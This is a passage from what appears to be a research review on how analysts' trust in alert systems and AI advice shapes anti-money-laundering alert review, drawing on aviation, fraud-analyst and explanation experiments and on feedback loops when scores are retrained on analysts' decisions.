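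Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms make people rely less on the system's silence as well as respond less to its alerts, possibly because obvious errors lower their trust in the whole system. They also suggested that students were looking at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. This is hard to rule out, because the aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so an alarm usually followed silence at the start of a trial. Analysts at the hypothetical bank would have no such reason to look, because only about 2% of customer-months there produce an alert.

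Later results give less support for a spillover. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students relied on silence almost completely whether 10, 30 or 50% of alarms were true. However, the experiment wasn't designed to detect a spillover, and silence was most reliable in the groups with the most false alarms. In Schuler's experiment with 125 people, participants adjusted to alarms and to silence separately. Bank analysts could plausibly do the same, distrusting alerts while still trusting silence.

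People relied less on an alert system's silence when they learned about its misses. Manzey and colleagues let students practise with feedback, then showed them exactly how many faults the system missed. When the share of correct silences fell from 98 to 93%, students who could check silences went from checking almost none to checking about 40%. Students using Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the faults it failed to report. These results support the idea that a lack of information about misses is the main reason analysts don't correct their trust in silence. But even with that information, analysts would need permission and time to look at customers without alerts.

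### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can leave people worse off than having no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 to 72%, so the familiar 70% figure is only a rough estimate.

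Dixon and colleagues found that an aid can harm performance, and that the kind of error it makes matters as well as the number. Both the aid prone to false alarms and the aid prone to misses were right 60% of the time. Students using the aid prone to false alarms took 1.91 seconds on average to report a fault, against 0.82 seconds for students with no aid, and were worse at telling faults from normal readings. Students using the miss-prone aid spotted faults about as well as students with no aid.

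The threshold is of little use in a bank because it counts cases where the software correctly raises no alert as well as correct alerts. Software that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would be right in 99.9% of the hypothetical bank's customer-months.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool passed their threshold when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and failed when they counted none. They also found no statistically reliable link between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped, so their analysis provides no minimum share of true alerts that a bank could compare with its own 4%.

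A comparison with "no aid" also requires a task that people can do unaided. Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw data. No team of analysts could read a million customer-months, so even a poor alert system may be better than none. The comparison makes more sense for a score that a bank adds to existing alerts, because analysts could work through the same queue in date order without it and see whether they found fewer cases.

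### How trust moves after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial, whereas many experiments measure it only once, at the end. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one of those pictures and a new one. Participants chose a picture, saw an automatic aid's recommendation, and could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right, and therefore whether the aid was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

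The table gives the average change in trust for each combination that occurred often enough to analyse.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong recommendations changed trust more than right ones did. When the person was right throughout, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. When the person was wrong throughout, the ratio was about 2.6. Yang and colleagues measured both differences at just over 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect.

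Simple arithmetic could produce much of this effect, which researchers often describe as a bias towards negative events. Suppose a person's trust is the percentage of past recommendations that were right, and is now 75. A success moves it towards 100, which is 25 points away, while a failure moves it towards zero, which is 75 points away. The failure therefore moves it three times as far, even though the person weighs both equally. In this experiment, average trust at the end was between 57 and 82, so participants had more room to lose trust than to gain it.

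For an analyst who already expects only 4% of alerts to be true, the same arithmetic gives the opposite result. One true alert would raise a running average 24 times as much as one false alert would lower it, so trust would jump after a true alert and then drift down over the next 25 or so alerts. The finding that people lose trust quickly and gain it slowly comes from studies of aids that are usually right, and it may not hold for alerts that are usually wrong.

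Outcome bias means judging a decision by its outcome instead of its quality. When participants started with the right answer and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Outcome bias may not explain this difference. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so those whose final answer was wrong had also followed the bad advice. They may have lost more trust because following the aid had made them give up a correct answer. When the aid was right, Yang and colleagues found that a good final outcome made no reliable difference to trust.

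An analyst might react similarly to a low score on a customer who later turns out to be laundering money. One who closed the alert because of the score would probably lose more trust in the score than one who escalated the alert anyway, though it was equally wrong in both cases. Usually, however, neither analyst would find out that the score was wrong.

A contrast effect occurs when one judgment influences another made next to it. In this case, trust in the aid rose more after a correct recommendation if the participant had first been wrong (1.9 points against 1.2, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations). A failure also seemed to reduce trust more if the participant had first been right, but this result was not statistically significant. If this second effect is real, a false alert that an analyst can dismiss at a glance may damage trust more than one that takes an hour to resolve.

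The average size of each change in trust didn't depend reliably on whether the aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Final trust was 57, 74 and 82 points at those accuracy levels, lower for less accurate aids because they failed more often.

### Rebuilding trust after an error

The same measurements suggest that, when the person was right throughout, about three successes made up for the trust lost after one failure. If the failure had led the person to abandon a correct answer, it took about four such successes.

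In an older, longer experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), described by Yang and colleagues, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, including practice. Their trust rose gradually while a pump worked well and fell sharply after each of two faults.

In both experiments, people could see the system succeed again soon after it failed. Bank analysts rarely can, especially after a miss. If a police inquiry reveals a launderer whom the system never flagged, the analyst may put less trust in the absence of an alert, and no later event will show that the system has begun to catch such customers. Trust could then stay too low, or recover only because people forget the miss.

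Telling people how an aid performs could replace some of this missing experience. Schuler found that participants given figures on an aid's reliability adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. Those given figures also had feedback after each trial, so figures could matter more to people who get none, although the experiment didn't test that.

### Missing rare targets

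Analysts may miss true alerts even if they trust the system as much as they should. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and later tests found the same in professional screeners. This low-prevalence effect occurs even without an alarm system. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

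If the effect carries over to alerts, analysts could miss many more of the true ones. Suppose, using invented percentages, that analysts recognise 90% of true alerts when half of all alerts are true, but only 70% when one in 26 is. The hypothetical bank would then wrongly close 240 of its 800 true alerts instead of 80. Reviewing would still be worthwhile at the costs used earlier, because analysts would need to recognise only about 26% of true alerts. But SAR yield would fall, and the bank might blame the alert system for its analysts' errors.

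In the bank's records, careless review caused by distrust would look the same as poor review caused by rarely seeing a true alert, but the remedies differ. Persuading analysts to trust the system more wouldn't help with the second problem. Raising the share of true alerts might help with both, and so might planted test cases.

The strength of the effect in a bank is uncertain, because reading account records for several minutes is very different from searching an image. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who checked alarms made few mistakes even when only 10% of the alarms were true, but their check gave them a definite answer. The rarity of true alarms probably causes more mistakes when the evidence is ambiguous, because the analyst's expectations then influence the decision more.

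### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Laboratory results from students don't always hold for professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 warnings given to working controllers that two aircraft might come too close, and classed 47% of the warnings as false. Facilities with more false warnings did not have more missing or delayed responses to true ones, and aircraft there came too close no more often. This suggests that controllers had not learned to ignore the warnings.

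Controllers often acted before the warning came, because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. This probably protected them from the cry-wolf effect, but it also makes the effect harder to detect, because a controller who completely distrusted the warnings could still respond promptly to what the radar showed. Differences in traffic or staffing could also have affected the comparison between facilities.

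Analysts have no equivalent of the radar. An alert is often the first sign that a customer deserves attention, so analysts who neglect one can't count on having noticed the problem themselves. The study's encouraging results come from people who had their own view of the situation, and are little evidence about people who depend on alerts to know where to look.

Other air traffic warnings are false nearly as often as bank alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. A bank's false-positive share has the same weakness.

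*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes an even worse system in West Africa. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to real ones. A large bank has far more true alerts to study, but it has no record comparable to radar tracks that shows what really happened.

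### Applying the results to bank alerts

Even the least reliable alarms in these experiments were true more than twice as often as a typical bank alert. When 10% of alarms were true, the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment still checked most of them unless they were busy. If only 4% had been true, the students might have kept checking or given up. Extending the trend from Schuler's combined results wouldn't settle this, because a straight line fitted mostly to more accurate systems may not hold when accuracy is this low.

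The experiments were also short. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study typically finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes, and Manzey and colleagues' students made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes. An analyst may work with the same system for years, which is long enough for trust to stabilize, but also for boredom and habit to affect how carefully the analyst reads. But experienced analysts may learn which rules produce the most false alerts and review those alerts quickly without missing much.

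Bank analysts also have different incentives from the students in these experiments. Manzey and colleagues took away the same number of points for a miss as for a wasted response, and their students still checked unreliable alarms more than the scoring justified. A bank analyst who closes an alert on a customer later convicted of laundering could face serious trouble, while one who reviews an innocent customer loses only time. This should make analysts more cautious than the students, at least until the queue becomes too long. Managers who set daily targets for closed alerts encourage analysts to be less cautious.

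The lack of feedback probably makes the biggest difference. Participants in most of these experiments soon learned which alarms were true, so they could correct a mistaken view of the system. Without feedback, two analysts could see the same alerts for a year and end up trusting the system to different degrees because one reviewed more carefully and found more true cases.

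## Experiments with AI advice, including tests with fraud analysts

People who rarely learn whether a system was right have to base their opinion of it on something else. Researchers have studied this with AI models that advise on one case at a time, for example by predicting a person's income or recommending a drug. This advice is more like an alert score than a simple alarm is, because it can come with a stated accuracy, a level of confidence or an explanation. Most participants were online workers or students, but two experiments tested professional fraud analysts, whose work is much closer to that of AML analysts.

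### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and agreement

A bank that installs a scoring model usually has test results it could show analysts. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments with laypeople to compare the effects of a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust by asking participants how much they trusted the model and counting how often participants changed a prediction to match it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what participants observed.

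AML analysts see so little evidence of a model's accuracy that they have almost no way to check a stated figure, and a misleading one could distort their trust for a long time. For example, the hypothetical bank could truthfully tell its analysts that its alert system is right in 98% of customer-months, even though only 3.8% of the alerts they open will be true.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an AI system's stated accuracy. They found that understanding the accuracy figure better did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

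In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that people with no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases they felt confident about. AML analysts are closer to this position than to that of people who see a model's accuracy in practice, because they seldom learn whether their decision on an alert was right but can always compare it with the model's score.

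How often a model agrees with a person is a fair guide to the model's quality only if the person is usually right. A model that made all the same mistakes as an analyst would always agree with that analyst, while a perfect model answering yes-or-no questions would agree only as often as the analyst was right. An analyst who is right on 90% of cases will disagree with a perfect model on 10% of them. One who is right on 65% will disagree with it on 35% and may conclude that the model is poor.

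Agreement with the analyst is an even weaker sign of a model's accuracy when few alerts are suspicious. Suppose that four of 100 alerts are suspicious, and that an analyst escalates two of those four and closes the other 98 alerts. A useless model that recommends closing every alert matches the analyst's decisions on 98 alerts. So does a perfect model that escalates all four suspicious alerts, because it differs only on the two that the analyst missed. The analyst could tell the models apart by reviewing the alerts on which they disagreed with the analyst, but people who are confident in their first decision have little reason to do so.

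### Showing how confident the model is

Even an accurate model is more reliable on some cases than on others, so people might use its advice better if they saw its confidence in each prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people in the data, participants made their own prediction, received information from a model, and chose which of the two predictions to submit. They then learned whether each prediction was right. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for example that it was correct for eight out of ten similar people.

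Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it followed the model about equally often at every confidence level, even though they had feedback after each case. In Lee and See's terms, showing confidence improved the resolution of people's trust.

Showing participants the model's confidence did not improve their decisions. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was very high, people rarely disagreed with it, so the confidence figure could prevent few mistakes. When its confidence was low, people should have relied on their own judgment, but they also found those cases difficult and were still less accurate than the model.

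AML analysts may have more to contribute, because they can find out facts that the model lacks, such as a bakery's busy Christmas trade. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful attribute, from one version of the model and telling participants about it. This made no reliable difference to how often participants chose the model's prediction, but the weaker model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%), so knowing marital status gave them little advantage. A fact that explains all of a customer's unusual deposits could help an analyst far more.

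A well-calibrated alert score already shows the model's confidence, and in a typical queue most alerts would be scored as almost certainly innocent. If analysts reacted as these participants did, they would defer to the model most readily on low-scoring alerts. They would nearly always be right, but would miss any true alerts that had received low scores.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think about a case before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI's suggestions were right 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they had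 to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these "forcing" designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

The table shows how participants did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
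| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people with no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants resisted more of the AI's good suggestions as well as more of its bad ones. A rough calculation from these averages shows that when the AI was right, participants picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, but only about 67% with the forcing designs.

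None of the three forcing designs did reliably better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best one. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank that chose the design its analysts said they trusted most might choose badly.

People who answer before the AI does may also hold on to a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially after they saw the AI's answer, but only to 49.8%, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They would probably have done better by accepting every AI answer. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting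 recommendation by about 42%. The explanations didn't help, and accuracy after them was 48.8%. These figures are imprecise because the statistics imply there were only about 27 participants.

A bank would find it hard to hide a score completely. If the score orders the queue, analysts know that the alerts at the top got the highest scores for suspicion, even if they can't see the numbers. The extra effort of recording a provisional decision would matter less in AML than in an experiment with pictures of meals, because it takes only a few seconds for an analyst who has already spent twenty minutes on an alert.

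### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice bad advice, as they are supposed to. The participants were 257 medical students in China, who each worked through 15 written cases. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be the right treatment. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which was right in about 73% of cases, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw an explanation of the advice.

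When the advice was right, students gave the correct drug 93.7% of their points if the advice came with an explanation and 87.4% if it didn't. When the advice was wrong, they gave the correct drug 9.4% with an explanation and 14.3% without one. Explanations therefore made students follow the advice more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Students whose first choice had been correct suffered most from wrong advice. They then gave the correct drug 21.3% of their points with an explanation and 35.7% without one.

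Khanna and colleagues argue that language models explain right and wrong answers equally fluently, but people treat a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Analysts could make this mistake with products like the FIS agent, which recommends an outcome and gives reasons. A well-written explanation of why the bakery's deposits are innocent would read much the same if the bakery were laundering money.

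The researchers also calculated how accurate the model would have to be to justify the way each student updated. A student who moves from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug has reacted as if the model were right about 77% of the time. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its own formula gives 77%.) The averages were as follows:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
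| Advice was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the model's true accuracy of about 73%. The paper emphasises the 15-point gap between 73% and 88.2%, but explanations added only about four of those points. Some of the remaining gap may be reasonable, because a correct recommendation can remind students of something they had forgotten, giving them a reason to accept it besides the model's accuracy. That justification is less convincing when the advice was wrong.

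Some students saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, while others saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the explanations more harmful, because students lost 6.6 points when wrong advice was explained with probabilities and 3.1 when it was explained without them. Yet when the advice was wrong and came with an explanation, students who saw probabilities gave the correct drug more of their points (11.6% against 7.3%). The model's second choice was probably correct in some of these cases. An analyst could likewise benefit from seeing the most likely alternative to a recommended disposition.

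Across all cases, explanations raised the points placed on the correct drug by 3.3, because the advice was usually right. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. The gain would disappear if mistakes following wrong advice were about three and a half times as serious as other mistakes. In a bank, a wrong recommendation to close an alert can lead to a missed case, which cost 100 times as much as a review in the earlier illustration. Explanations could therefore lead to more correct dispositions and still leave the bank worse off.

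Other experiments found mixed effects of explanations on confidence. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested a robo-adviser, a program that recommends financial products to customers, and found that some explanations increased trust even when the recommendation did not suit the customer. But *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence that explanations made people more confident, although the AI's predictions alone raised confidence slightly. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the nine people who saw explanations did not follow the model any more selectively than people who saw none, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

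### Fraud analysts with and without a score

The evidence closest to AML work comes from three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real card payments to an online retailer. The retailer's fraud model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts mostly review the ones in between. So they see the payments the model is least sure about, much as a bank's analysts would if software closed the low-scoring alerts.

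Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 of these payments in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the payment's details, such as the shipping address and the card's history. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they saw the score with an explanation from one of three common methods, LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, with green for those that lowered it and red for those that raised it. Analysts had to approve or decline every payment.

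| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

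The score made the analysts about 25% faster but seemed to make them much less accurate. Half the payments were fraudulent, so tossing a coin would have been about as accurate as reviewing them with the score. Jesus and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was uncertain about all these payments. An analyst who trusted the score because it worked well on payments overall would have trusted it too much on these.

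The evidence for a loss of accuracy is weak, however. The difference was significant at the 10% level the researchers used (p = 0.08), but not at the usual 5%. The batch of payments with scores also seems to have contained more fraud, as the published percentages fit 104 frauds in that batch and 92 in the batch without scores. The analysts approved most payments, so extra fraud in a batch would have lowered their accuracy even if the score had no effect. With the same mix in both batches, the gap would have been about seven percentage points instead of eleven.

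The explanations appear to have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations restored accuracy, or even that much accuracy had been lost.

### A stricter test with the same analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to normal work. The same three analysts reviewed payments they had not seen before, 500 for each kind of information. The researchers kept the real share of fraud, 15%, instead of raising it to half. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague.

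The researchers added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed randomly chosen facts, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an internet address. If real explanations helped because of their content, they should have worked better than the fake ones.

Since approving everything would be right 85% of the time, Amarasinghe and colleagues did not rely on accuracy alone. They also measured "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, it works out as

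regret = (3 × missed fraud + 0.8 × legitimate payments declined) / (4 × all legitimate payments),

where each quantity is an amount in dollars. Missed fraud counts three times because it also brings fees and attracts more fraud. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing later purchases worth three times as much. The 4 in the denominator is the sale plus those later purchases. If fraudulent and legitimate payments were worth the same on average, approving everything would give a regret of about 13%.

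| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
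| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random facts | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, almost entirely because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They still missed about half of the fraud. Because missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate payment, regret improved only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. A bank could see the same pattern if a score helped its analysts close innocent alerts but not recognise suspicious ones.

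The score also saved about 28 seconds per payment, though much of this probably came from fewer escalations. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. If the average times include those minutes, as their method implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds, and the analysts were only about six seconds faster. The researchers treated every escalated payment as correctly decided, so they could not measure senior colleagues' mistakes.

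Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not reliably change regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught. The real explanations did no better than the fake ones. But explanations made analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the payment details alone and 24% with the score. This rose to 27% with SHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for SHAP was not statistically significant. LIME also had the highest regret, though it was not reliably different from regret with the score alone.

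Analysts' confidence fell back when the explanations were fake, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. Their decisions stayed much the same, which suggests that the real explanations had not influenced those decisions much either. One analyst also judged the system by agreement, saying in an interview that their willingness to consider an explanation depended on whether explanations consistently made sense given their past experience.

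These results suggest that a bank could mistake a popular explanation for a useful one if it asked its analysts how confident they felt. Analysts were more confident when they saw the score, which was partly justified because they also declined fewer legitimate payments. They were more confident still when they saw explanations, but without any such improvement.

### Why the two experiments disagree

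Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the first experiment's artificial mix of payments, half of them fraudulent, may have distorted its results, because analysts used to seeing little fraud could easily approve too many payments. The mix explains part of the difference between the experiments. If analysts caught fraud and wrongly declined payments at the first experiment's rates in a batch with 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 77% with payment details alone, almost exactly what the second experiment found. With details and the score, it would be 72%, ten points below the second experiment's result.

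Something besides the mix must therefore explain the rest. Part of it could be chance, since the first experiment had only about 90 legitimate payments in the batch with scores, and a few decisions could noticeably change its results. Escalation may also have mattered, because analysts in the second experiment could pass on the payments that confused them most.

Practice could also explain some of the increase in speed and confidence after the first stage, because the analysts in both experiments always saw payment details alone first, then the score, and explanations last. Practice can't explain all of it, since confidence fell again with the fake explanations, which came after the real ones.

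The second experiment deserves more weight because it had more payments, a realistic share of fraud and a measure that accounts for the cost of mistakes. But both experiments tested the same three people, so the extra payments make it easier to tell how those three reacted without showing whether other analysts would react the same way. Both also report results for all decisions combined, so they don't show how often analysts followed a misleading score, which would be the most direct evidence of over-trust.

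### Applying the fraud results to money laundering

When someone uses a stolen card, its owner is likely to notice and dispute the charge, so the retailer learns that the payment was fraudulent. The researchers could therefore check analysts' decisions against what really happened. Laundering usually has no victim at the bank to report it, so researchers who repeated the experiment with AML alerts would probably have to compare analysts' decisions with the bank's earlier decisions about whether to file a report, which are also only judgments.

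The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their normal work they usually receive feedback on their performance, including examples of payments they classified wrongly. They received none during the experiment, so in that respect it was more like AML work than their usual job is. But years of feedback may have helped form the expectations they brought to it, and a new AML analyst would have no similar feedback to draw on.

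The tasks also differ. Fraud analysts decided on most payments in about a minute, whereas an AML analyst may spend twenty minutes or more gathering records and writing up reasons. The extra time could make the score less influential, because the analyst has more other evidence to consider. It could also make accepting the score more tempting at the end of a long day, because that would save twenty minutes instead of a few seconds. In addition, 15% of the fraud analysts' payments were fraudulent, several times the typical share of AML alerts worth reporting, so AML analysts would have even fewer chances to see a high score turn out to be right.

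### Experiments with AML staff

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that gave AML analysts alerts with and without a score and measured how their decisions changed. Banks and software vendors may have run such tests privately.

The closest recent study, *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), asked 24 people with experience in areas such as compliance and cryptocurrency transactions to rate two explanations for each of two suspicious cases. One explanation listed features of the transaction, while the other described in ordinary language how the money had moved and why this was suspicious. Participants rated the second kind higher on trust, clarity and usefulness.

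The study did not ask participants to decide whether a case was suspicious, so it can't show whether their trust was justified. It also did not test how they would react to a convincing explanation of a false alert. The statistics are unreliable. For trust in the first case, the paper reports a test statistic of 2.35 and a p-value below 0.004, but with 24 participants that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. In the fraud experiments, confidence rose but performance did not, so higher ratings alone are weak evidence that an explanation helps.

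*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) includes favourable comments from three analysts who used AI-written explanations in a live AML system, but it describes a deployment, not a controlled experiment. In police work, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts looking for crimes by the same offender frequently checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods. AML analysts can similarly read the account records before they accept a recommendation, but this takes time and won't reveal a suspicious customer whom their own methods would also have missed.

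## What happens when the score learns from analysts' decisions

In experiments with AI advice, the model usually stays the same, but a bank has to retrain its alert score as customers and criminals change their habits. The bank retrains it mainly on analysts' decisions about earlier alerts. If analysts trust low scores and review those alerts less carefully, their mistakes become training data for the next version of the score. No published study seems to follow this loop through several rounds of retraining at a real bank. The argument that this loop exists is based on arithmetic, studies of the separate steps and simulations.

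### From a disposition to a label

A model that scores alerts learns from past alerts with known answers, called labels. Suppose an analyst closes the bakery's alert. The bank stores the alert's facts, such as the deposits and account history, with the label 0 for "not suspicious". If the analyst had reported the bakery, the label would be 1. A program then searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the facts, and the bank uses it to score new alerts. The next shop with a run of small cash deposits will probably get a slightly lower score, so an analyst may review it less carefully or never see it. If an analyst does review it, that decision becomes another label.

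Banks use dispositions because they rarely find out whether a suspect was guilty. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, built a model for DNB, Norway's largest bank. They argue that such a model should predict reports anyway, because a bank's legal task is to decide what is suspicious, whatever a court later finds. This is reasonable, but the model is then trained to reproduce the analysts' judgment, including their mistakes. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, cite earlier evidence that experienced AML professionals assess risk no better than novices when researchers compare both with court outcomes.

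If an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a launderer, that launderer is labeled as innocent in the training data. *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulator for testing AML models, lets researchers deliberately add this and other kinds of errors to their data.

Analysts' decisions can also be inputs to a model. DNB's model has 18 variables that summarise how often the sender's and receiver's earlier transactions led to an alert, a case or a report. The model by Eddin and colleagues can trace random paths through the network of transfers to measure how close an account is to known suspicious ones. Carelessly closing an alert could therefore make both the customer and the people who trade with that customer look safer next time.

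### How more misses can look like better accuracy

In a simplified example, a band of 1,000 low-scoring alerts contains 30 that are truly suspicious, and analysts never report an innocent customer. At first, the analysts review the alerts carefully and recognise 80% of the suspicious ones. Once they trust low scores, they look less closely and recognise 40%.

| | Careful review | Less careful review |
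|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts | 30 | 30 |
| Reported | 24 | 12 |
| Missed | 6 | 18 |
| SAR yield | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Alerts where "close" matches the disposition | 976 | 988 |
| Alerts where "close" is correct | 970 | 970 |

A model that recommends closing every alert in the band is correct on 97% of them in both periods. Its measured accuracy still rises from 97.6% to 98.8%, because analysts miss three times as many suspicious alerts in the second period. A model trained on the second period's dispositions would estimate that 1.2% of these alerts are suspicious, when the true figure is 3%. It would also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same dispositions.

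At the costs used earlier ($50 for a review and $5,000 for a miss), an alert is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being suspicious. If recognition fell to 30%, the yield would be 0.9%, and a bank that mistook this yield for the true rate of suspicious alerts would suppress the band. Reviews that careless aren't worth doing, since each costs $50 and avoids only $45 in losses on average. But careful reviews of the same alerts would each avoid $120 in losses on average, so the bank should improve the reviews instead of stopping them.

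The bank couldn't detect the problem from these records, because they would be the same whether its analysts had missed three suspicious alerts or 18. If the band had really become safer and contained only 15 suspicious alerts, careful analysts would also have filed 12 reports and closed 988 alerts.

The loop can also preserve a ranking error. Suppose a second band of 1,000 alerts contains only 20 suspicious ones, but the old model wrongly scored it higher than the first band. Analysts read these alerts carefully and report 16. The recorded yield is 1.6% for the second band and 1.2% for the first, so the new model keeps the wrong order.

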